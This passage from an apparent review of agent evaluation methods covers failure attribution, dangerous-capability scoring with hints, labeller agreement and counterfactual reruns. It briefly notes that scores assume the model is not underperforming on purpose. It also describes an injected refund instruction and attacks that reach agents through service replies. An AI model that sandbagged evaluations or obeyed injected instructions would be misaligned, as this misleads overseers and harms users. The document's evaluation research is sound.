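The gain from a perfect part also depends on the actions available to the agent. Perfect knowledge of the market brought a clear gain when the allocation could be tailored to each state, but a gain too small to distinguish from zero when the only option was to switch between two fixed portfolios. Likewise, a perfect planner improves results only if the harness allows actions that use its information.

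### A scripted planner for a robot arm

In robotics, a program that reads the exact position of every object can stand in for a perfect planner. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) compared such a program with Llama-3, an older open language model, in a simulation where a robot arm picks up a red block and places it in a target area. The two runs in each of the 75 pairs had the same starting positions, random seed and injected fault, so only the planner differed. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

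| Fault | Pairs | Scripted planner | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed sensor data | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed data and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted planner output | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

Replacing the language model with a perfect planner raised overall success by 20 points, but the whole difference came from the runs in which Joy deliberately corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60 pairs of runs, either both planners succeeded or both failed.

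After Llama-3 wrote its plan in JSON, the corruption deleted parts of it or cut it short. A format checker then rejected the plan, and the arm never moved. The scripted planner passes its plan directly to the controller without using JSON, so this fault could not affect it. The 20 points therefore measure how easily the connection between the planner and the controller breaks. A fairer test would send both plans through the same connection and corrupt both. The fault may also have been harsher than intended. By the published formula, the mildest setting should have corrupted about 46% of outputs, yet Llama-3 failed all five runs at that setting.

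Joy goes further and concludes that the language model had no reasoning deficit under the physical faults. But the experiment had little chance of revealing one, because every run needed the same short sequence of moves, which Llama-3 got right whenever nothing went wrong. Success then depended on whether the block slipped or the target was within reach.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hid a difference between the scripted planner and Llama-3. When targets were a medium distance out of reach, both results counted as failures, but the scripted planner's block ended up 22 centimetres from the centre of the target area and Llama-3's ended up 32 centimetres away.

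### Graded help in tests of dangerous capabilities

Similar methods can help assess what a model is capable of at all. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with or carry out something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. Recording only that an agent failed leaves out how close it came. An agent that needed one hint to finish is much closer to being dangerous than one that never got started, because a person who wanted to misuse it could supply the hint.

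Evaluators therefore began to measure how much help an agent needs. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided long tasks into milestones to give agents partial credit. They also had experts choose among several next actions that the agent had proposed, and measured this help in bits. Picking one of *N* options supplies up to log₂(*N*) bits, so a choice among 16 proposals provides at most 4.

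Suppose an expert chooses among 16 actions proposed by the model at three points in a task. Each choice supplies 4 bits, for a total of 12. If only one proposal would work each time, choosing at random would get all three right about once in 4,096 attempts. The expert does part of the planning, but the model still has to propose the actions and carry them out. The bit count is the same whether a beginner could spot the right option or only a specialist could.

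*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives agents help as a series of questions. Its 40 tasks come from security competitions in which a team has to find a secret string, the flag. In one task, the first of five questions asks which file contains the account credentials, the next three concern a weakness in the login code, and the last asks for the flag. The questions supply much of the plan by telling the agent what to look for and in what order.

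The benchmark gives three scores: the share of flags found without help, the share found with the questions, and the average share of questions answered correctly.

| Model (2024) | Flags without help | Flags with questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

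The questions doubled Llama's score, made no difference to o1-preview's and slightly lowered Claude's. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude's drop amounts to a single task, and it disappeared when each model got three attempts. If a lack of direction had been the main obstacle, the questions should have helped every model.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra turns. Agents had 15 turns for a whole task without the questions and 5 turns per question with them, so a task with five questions allowed up to 25 turns.

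In *AutoPenBench* (2024), a person gave the agent one subtask at a time, read its report, and decided what it should do next. This was more help than a fixed list of questions, because the person could adapt the plan to what the agent had found.

Far stronger models have replaced all of these, and some evaluators now score whole operations. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* argues that solving isolated tasks and sustaining an intrusion from start to finish are different capabilities. An attacker has to chain many tasks, avoid detection and keep to a plan across several phases. Giving an agent each subtask doesn't test whether it can carry out a whole operation.

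All of these scores, with or without help, assume that the model is doing its best.

### Advice from AI, laboratory work by people

Some dangerous capabilities are a concern because a model might advise a person who then does the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that represent stages in producing a virus. They got no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed.

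The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this too could be chance.

The AI group did better more consistently when measured by partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Evaluators of agents use milestones because pass-or-fail measures miss this kind of progress.

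The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

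The results don't show whether the advice or the laboratory work was the larger obstacle, but there is evidence of problems with the advice. The models often gave wrong answers on the task of choosing genetic sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as people without it.

Written advice also seems to have been a poor substitute for seeing the work done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Good advice would have raised completion very little if beginners couldn't follow it. In the two-by-two table's terms, both parts were imperfect in this trial. Separating their effects would take a group of beginners with expert advisers and a group of trained biologists with the same AI.

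## Assigning blame by reading the record of a failed run

Replacing part of an agent means running it again, sometimes hundreds of times. Reading trajectories that already exist takes far fewer resources. An evaluator collects failed runs, writes a list of failure categories, has people or language models assign each run to a category, and counts the results. This gives the share of failures attributed to planning, execution or another category. The shares depend heavily on how the evaluator divides failures into categories, and on which error the labellers pick when a run contains several.

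### Failures that were not the agent's

Some runs recorded as failures didn't fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read every run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and labelled it without seeing the other's labels. Two groups of people then did the same for all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label stood, and if they disagreed, a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had given.

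The labellers in this July 2026 audit first judged the benchmark's verdict. They named a cause only if the agent had really failed.

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Good result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
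| AssistantBench | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker marked the run as failed. In an AssistantBench run, the agent got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

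The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The audit also can't show how often checkers pass a bad run, because it included only runs scored as failures.

An evaluator who doesn't screen failed runs first will look for a planning or execution error in runs that contain neither. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, has annotators discard a run before labelling it if the answer is acceptable except for a detail such as rounding, the question is ambiguous or out of date, the record is incomplete, or the decisive evidence never entered the record, for instance because the search engine returned nothing. The annotators kept 1,243 failed runs.

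### Twenty-seven clicks on the same button

Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 real failures into three tiers.

| Tier | Runs | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification | 43 | 35.2% | Looping without a new plan (20), violating the specification (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Grounding (9), tool arguments (6), losing earlier information (2) |
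| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping too early (8), missed or wrong check (4) |
| Outside the tiers | 6 | 4.9% | |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% | |

Execution errors were the least common of the three, which fits OSWorld 2.0's finding that agents rarely failed because they couldn't operate the interface. The division between planning and verification errors is much less reliable.

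In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Under the audit's rule, such a run is a planning failure if the agent couldn't come up with another approach, and a verification failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that the click did nothing. The clicks and screenshots can look identical, so the labeller has to use the agent's written reasoning to infer what it understood. If the first click had missed the button, the run could also count as a grounding failure, because the audit assigns each run to the earliest error that made it fail.

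Repetition of one kind or the other accounts for 56 of the 122 failures. If the labellers had put all 56 under planning, planning would have had 65% of the failures and verification 10%. If they had put all 56 under verification, planning would have had 19% and verification 56%.

The verification tier also makes it hard to say whether planning or execution causes more failures. An agent that decides not to read the calendar back has chosen its next action badly, which is planning. An agent that looks at the page but doesn't notice that it hasn't changed has misread the screen, which isn't clearly planning or execution. Counting all 48 verification failures as planning would raise planning to 75% of the total, whereas counting them as execution would put execution at 53% and leave planning at 35%.

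### How far the labellers agreed

The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the runs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the runs were real failures. Two judges who usually answer "real failure" will often agree by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what one would expect if each judge kept its own mix of labels but assigned them to runs at random. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' κ for verdicts was 0.71, which implies a chance agreement of about 75%:

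(0.927 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.71

Agreement on causes was only κ = 0.41. About 11 of the models' 74 disagreements were over the verdict. In the other 63 or so, the models agreed on the verdict but chose different categories.

Human labellers did not resolve the disagreement either. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, agreement (κ) was 0.59 between the two human groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. Low agreement is expected here because these runs include every case that divided the models. But the share of verdicts that each labeller considered wrong also varied, from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups, so the overall figure of 15.3% would probably have been different with other labellers.

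### What other lists count as planning

Dong and colleagues adapted their categories from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025 for teams of cooperating agents. It organises 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups of failure modes: problems in the design of the system, such as disobeying the task specification; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and poor verification. The Berkeley researchers had a language model label the traces and compared its labels with those of experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77.

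None of MAST's groups corresponds to planning or execution, so Dong and colleagues had to decide where each failure mode belonged. They classified a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action as an execution error, and they divided repeated steps between planning and verification.

HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, uses yet another list. The researchers collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models working on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Their seven categories can overlap, so one run may receive several:

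- **Environment:** the surroundings change or an action fails, and the agent doesn't notice.
- **Instruction:** the instruction is unclear, or the agent misunderstands it.
- **False assumption:** the agent takes something for granted without checking.
- **Planning error:** the agent makes a bad sub-plan or chooses a bad action.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its context.
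- **History error accumulation:** an early mistake spreads through later steps.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent loses information that no longer fits in its context.

HORIZON's planning category is narrower than the audit's. A typical planning error in HORIZON is deleting a database backup before the transfer has finished. Breaking the user's instructions usually falls under another heading, whereas the audit counts it as planning. HORIZON also has no separate category for verification or grounding. The next table shows where four failures would probably fall in each list.

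| Failure | Audit | MAST | HORIZON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a second meeting instead of moving the first | Planning | System design | Instruction or planning error |
| Entering 13:00 after noting 15:00 | Execution | Misalignment | No clear category |
| Clicking a button 27 times without effect | Planning or verification | System design | History error accumulation |
| Not reading the calendar back | Verification | Verification | No clear category |

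Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of HORIZON's failures to "process-level risks". This category includes misunderstood instructions, changes in the environment and accumulated errors as well as planning problems, so the figure doesn't measure planning failures alone. They conclude that planning and memory problems become dominant as tasks get longer.

Two experts who labelled 40 of the failed runs agreed with a κ of 0.61. A model judge and one human annotator agreed with a κ of 0.84, also on 40 runs. The higher κ may mean that the judge applies the categories the way that annotator does, which wouldn't make its labels more accurate than a second expert's.

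Counting error categories only in failed runs can also make a common error look like a cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs too. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, so it may well have contributed to the failures. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so the error doesn't always lead to failure.

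### Naming the decisive step

A category indicates what kind of error to look for but not where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test of whether language models can find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have up to 130 steps.

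The target is the *decisive error*. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later steps accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts.

The annotators read the logs and imagined the correction instead of performing the experiment that the definition describes. The result depends on what it means to adjust the later steps. If it means making every later step correct, then fixing the first mistake always rescues the run, even if that mistake did no harm. If it means letting the agents continue as they normally would, nobody can tell from the log alone whether they would have succeeded.

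Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per run. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same errors using three methods. In the *all-at-once* method, it received the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the *binary search* method, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. The table averages results with and without access to the task's correct answer.

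| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Averaged over short and long logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once helped GPT-4o identify the agent, but it then did worse than chance at identifying the step in short logs. In long logs, though, 43% of the steps it chose this way were within five steps of the labelled one.

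The methods were more useful for the long logs as a group. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures, which may be all a developer needs to know when deciding which agent to improve.

### Two readers of the same calendar run

Suppose two people label an expanded version of the run in which the auditors' meeting ended up at the wrong hour:

1. The agent plans to find the meeting, update it and read the calendar back.
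2. It finds the Tuesday meeting and notes the new time, Thursday at 15:00.
3. It calls the update tool with 13:00 as the start time.
4. The tool replies that the meeting now starts on Thursday at 13:00.
5. The agent skips the planned check and tells the user that the meeting is at 15:00.

The first reader blames step 3 and calls it an execution error, because the agent entered a time it hadn't intended. The second blames step 5 and calls it a verification error, because the tool's reply showed the wrong time and the agent had planned a check. Correcting either step could have prevented the failure.

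Each answer follows a published rule. Who&When selects the earliest decisive error, which is step 3. Another benchmark, TraceElephant, treats a mistake as recoverable while a later part of the system is still responsible for catching it. If checking is a defined part of this agent's job, the blame moves to step 5 under TraceElephant's rule.

These readers agree about what happened and disagree only about which error to count. Small changes to the run would make them disagree for other reasons.

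| Source of disagreement | Change to the run | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest or most visible error | None | A written rule for choosing between them |
| Missing evidence | The log omits a note that the auditors are two hours ahead, so 13:00 may have been a deliberate conversion | Recording everything the agent saw |
| Several sufficient causes | The agent also chose the wrong Thursday, so correcting the hour alone would not help | Allowing more than one label |
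| Faulty environment or checker | The calendar stores times in a zone two hours behind the user's, so 13:00 is correct, but the checker looks for "15:00" | Checking the verdict first |

A majority vote could produce a single label in each case, but that label wouldn't show why the readers disagreed. In the third case, if the agent would have repeated its other mistake, no single correction would make the run succeed, so no step would meet Who&When's definition.

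### Recording what the agent saw

TraceElephant deals mainly with missing evidence. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and context they received. TraceElephant's 220 failed runs include those inputs too, along with a description of each system.

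The judge in the main test was an agent that could look up parts of the record. With the full record and the task's correct answer, it named the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, accuracy fell to 54% for the component and 17% for the step. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy.

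Screenshots matter for the same reason. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the audit, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 identified 8 runs that had been wrongly marked as failures, down from 14, and Claude Sonnet identified 6, down from 10.

Early errors are hard to find even with a full record. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for errors early in the run and 52% for late ones. A poor division of the task may do no visible damage until much later, when a search fails or two results conflict. A judge that tends to blame the step where trouble becomes visible will therefore probably undercount planning errors.

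The responsible component is also a poor guide to whether the error was in planning or execution. A component that browses the web also plans, because it decides which pages to open and when to stop searching. Components that browsed the web, worked with files or edited code accounted for roughly half or more of TraceElephant's failures, while planners and orchestrators accounted for 18–29%. Since the first group's failures can include planning errors, these shares don't show that execution was the larger problem or contradict the audit.

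### When several answers are defensible

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MP-Bench, which allows a failure to be attributed to more than one step. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step that they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

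Some of the disagreement was over what a good plan would have been. In one example, one labeller expected the agents to begin with a web search and so counted starting with code as an error, while another thought it was acceptable. Labellers may disagree more about planning errors than about errors like a miscopied time, which they can spot without having a view on the best strategy.

When only one expert marks something as a mistake, that expert may have a defensible view, but may also have been careless or readier than the others to mark small mistakes. The experts who labelled Who&When discussed their doubtful cases, which would have removed some of these differences.

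MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, then compares that ranking with one based on how often a model marked each step over several runs. The score, nDCG, approaches 1 when the model's ranking puts the steps marked by the most experts first. With three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team's longer logs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

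From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Who&When results they used for comparison came from older models and a stricter measure. A ranking score of 0.44 doesn't mean the model found the right step 44% of the time.

Failed runs contain many errors that could be blamed for the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run was labelled "critical". Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 61.9%, and 6.6% went unrepaired but did no harm. The remaining 104, about two per run, lasted until the end. Counting the critical error, an evaluator who must pick one cause will often have three unrepaired errors to choose from.

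*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the requirement that correcting one step would rescue the run. It counts a step as contributing to a failure if the step is wrong, the agent never corrects it, and it helps cause the failure. This definition includes errors that cause a failure only in combination. Labellers no longer have to imagine a complete alternative run, but they still have to judge whether an error made a difference to the outcome.

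People can agree on which step was the critical error when the task is clear enough. Three annotators labelled critical errors for Qi and colleagues' benchmark. Their agreement (κ) was 0.91 on customer-service runs from τ²-bench, which average 29 steps, and 0.67 on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which average 120. In τ²-bench, a written company policy determines what the agent may do, which leaves less room for disagreement about what makes a good plan.

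### How accurate the judges are now

Newer models are much better than GPT-4o at finding the labelled step. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) published *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, which includes these results on part of Who&When:

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
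|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages fit a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If those are the counts, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on long logs is a single log.

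The method still makes a large difference. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first had a model map how information passed from step to step, then trace how suspicious steps affected later ones. With GLM-5.2, this found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When runs and came within three steps in 71.7%. Giving the same model the whole log at once found the exact step in 17.9%. (All the methods scored far higher on Who&When Pro, where researchers had deliberately inserted the errors.)

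The critical step is still difficult to find in long software tasks. Qi and colleagues gave seven models from 2025 and 2026 the full record of each run and asked them to identify that step. The best result was 52.5% on τ²-bench and 17.4% on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers' own system, which tracks whether the agent repaired each error, raised the SWE-Bench Pro figure to 24.4%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never identified the exact step in 143 long traces from the TRAIL benchmark.

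A judge can also score well without diagnosing anything. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time, so it couldn't compare a step with earlier ones. On 163 failures from the benchmark AFTraj, the classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. On the 55 failures that had arisen naturally, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. The classifier did better on the other 108, where the errors had been inserted, so the tie depended on how many of each kind the benchmark contained.

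A scoring rule that gives partial credit can hide the same weakness. In Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents were at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% under such a rule, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models, and the classifiers found the labelled step far more often than the models' own answers did. On short logs, the classifier for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found it 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the model's answers. Zheng and colleagues infer that the activations contain more information about the cause of a failure than the answers do. The classifiers may instead have learned what a labelled step usually looks like, as Xu and Gao's did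 with the inserted errors.

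## Assigning blame by changing a step and running again

The people who labelled Who&When had to imagine what would have happened without the agent's mistake, but an evaluator who can restart the run can test this. In the *counterfactual test*, the evaluator returns the agent and its environment to their state just before a suspected step, changes only that step, lets the agent continue on its own, and compares the outcome with what happens when the step is left unchanged.

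Who&When's definition of a decisive error leaves open how to determine what happens after a step is corrected. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) settles this by having the system itself rerun every later step, so nobody has to judge how those steps would have changed.

One new run is weak evidence, because an agent's outputs vary and it might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. The evaluator therefore needs to run both versions many times:

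effect of the correction = P(success, step corrected) − P(success, recorded step kept)

### Repairing the plan and repairing the click

Suppose an agent that uses a calendar app by clicking and typing has failed twice to move the auditors' meeting. In one run, it clicked "New event" instead of opening the Tuesday meeting and created a duplicate. In the other, it opened the right meeting, entered the right time and decided to click "Save", but the click landed five pixels below the button. It then reported success, although the calendar hadn't saved anything.

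The evaluator restores each run to the screen just before the error and continues it 20 times under each of three conditions. The results below are invented.

| Error | Recorded step kept | Agent chooses again | Step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "New event" | 2 of 20 succeed | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Missed the Save button | 8 of 20 succeed | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

To repair the plan, the evaluator replaces the first decision with "open the Tuesday meeting" and leaves the rest to the agent. Success rises by 65 percentage points, and later mistakes cause the five remaining failures. To repair the click, the evaluator keeps the decision to save and moves the pointer up onto the button. Success rises by 50 percentage points, from a higher starting rate than in the plan repair, because the agent sometimes noticed that the window was still open and clicked again.

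Both errors mattered, but the middle column shows that only the planning error was habitual. When the agent tried each step again, it seldom found the right plan but nearly always hit the button. Training it to click more accurately would probably do little for its success rate on this task.

With twenty runs per condition, the estimate for the click is uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. An evaluator needs about 95 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%.

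### Causes and coincidences

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading finished runs, however carefully, can't replace changing a step and running again. A label on a finished run can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. For example, an agent that is already stuck often repeats itself, and a reader may mistake the repetition for the cause. HORIZON has a category for early mistakes that spread through a run, but its researchers never resumed a run with the early mistake removed.

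Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced the same problem in their own analysis of ActBench, a collection of runs in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe. The malicious content reached the agent in a service's reply, rather than a local file, in 84.9% of the successful attacks they examined. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that service replies are more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local files, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't establish a difference in either direction.

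### Editing a plan and resuming

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the counterfactual test to debug teams of agents. In the main system they studied, an orchestrator writes plans and sends instructions to other agents, including WebSurfer, which browses the web. A model divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and identifies a suspected error in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction where the suspected error occurred, and the agents resume from there. The researchers ran each edited version three times.

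The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two sets of web tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on maths problems with a different team of agents. It is unclear how much the edits contributed, because some runs would probably have succeeded if resumed from the same point without an edit, and the main results include no such control. Two rival methods fixed none of the 26 failures in one set, but they worked from the end of the run instead of returning to the suspected step.

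Ma and colleagues also used the new runs to judge the original diagnosis. They counted it as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the team had carried out the edit in at least two runs, they counted the diagnosis as either partly confirmed or refuted, depending on how much progress the team made. Most other cases were inconclusive, usually because the team hadn't carried out the edit.

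| Tasks | Edits tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the model blamed WebSurfer for failing to find a data file that WebSurfer had already opened. The edit was an instruction to open the file. WebSurfer followed it, and the run still failed. Without the rerun, the failure might have been counted as a browsing error.

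Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each make the same failed run succeed. They also reviewed 29 of the labels in Who&When, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of these 14 cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones. When more than one repair works, choosing the earliest error gives a single answer, but a developer may have good reason to fix a later one, such as a missing check.

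*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the result of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. It proposes a faulty step, applies a repair designed for that diagnosis, and treats a change from failure to success as evidence about where the error was. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to inspect the runs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation, and the experiments included meaningless messages and messages at the wrong step as controls. These controls are valuable because almost any hint to look again might make a failed run succeed, whichever step it mentions.

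The rule for counting a rescue also affects which step is blamed. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any version leads to success. If the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns anyway, trying five versions would give a harmless step a 67% chance of being blamed. Requiring two successes in three runs, as Ma and colleagues did, would lower that chance to about 10%.

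### Letting the agent choose again

A corrected step has to come from somewhere, and the person or model that writes it may be wrong about what the agent should have done. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids this by having the same agent choose again. The method keeps all the recorded actions before a step, redraws that step from the unchanged model, and continues many times to see how often the run ends badly. (The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the history or switch models.)

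When the evaluator redraws a step, the agent also makes all its later choices again. In the run with the duplicate meeting, the agent opened the calendar, chose "New event" and filled in the form. If the evaluator restarts from before the agent opened the calendar, some of the new runs will succeed, but only because the agent gets another chance to avoid "New event". Opening the calendar would then wrongly look like part of the cause.

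Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference. For example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It finds the order, decides to issue the refund, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a courteous reply. The decision has already been made when the agent calls the tool, so the rule identifies the decision as a planning error and the call as a correctly executed step.

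The rule works less well when an agent has a chance to check its work. If the calendar agent sometimes reads the calendar back when its final step is rerun, the last step that makes a difference is its failure to check, but the earliest decisive error is still "New event". The answer can also change with the number of reruns, since a larger sample can detect a small effect at a later step.

Some runs fail only because two steps both went wrong, so fixing either would have prevented the failure. Shah tested this with an artificial model whose published figures fit two steps that each go wrong 30% of the time. In the recorded run, both had gone wrong. Rerunning the first step also reruns the second and lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a 91-point effect. Rerunning only the second lowers it to 30%, a 70-point effect. The two effects add up to 161 points, though there were only 91 to explain.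 Shapley averaging split the blame almost equally, at 44 and 45 points.

Other failures need two corrections. Suppose the agent picks the wrong Thursday and then enters the wrong hour. Correcting only the hour doesn't fix the run, because the date is still wrong. Correcting the date lets the agent enter the hour again, but if it gets the hour wrong 90% of the time, the success rate rises by only 10 percentage points. An evaluator who tests one step at a time could conclude that neither error mattered much, even though correcting both would fix the run.

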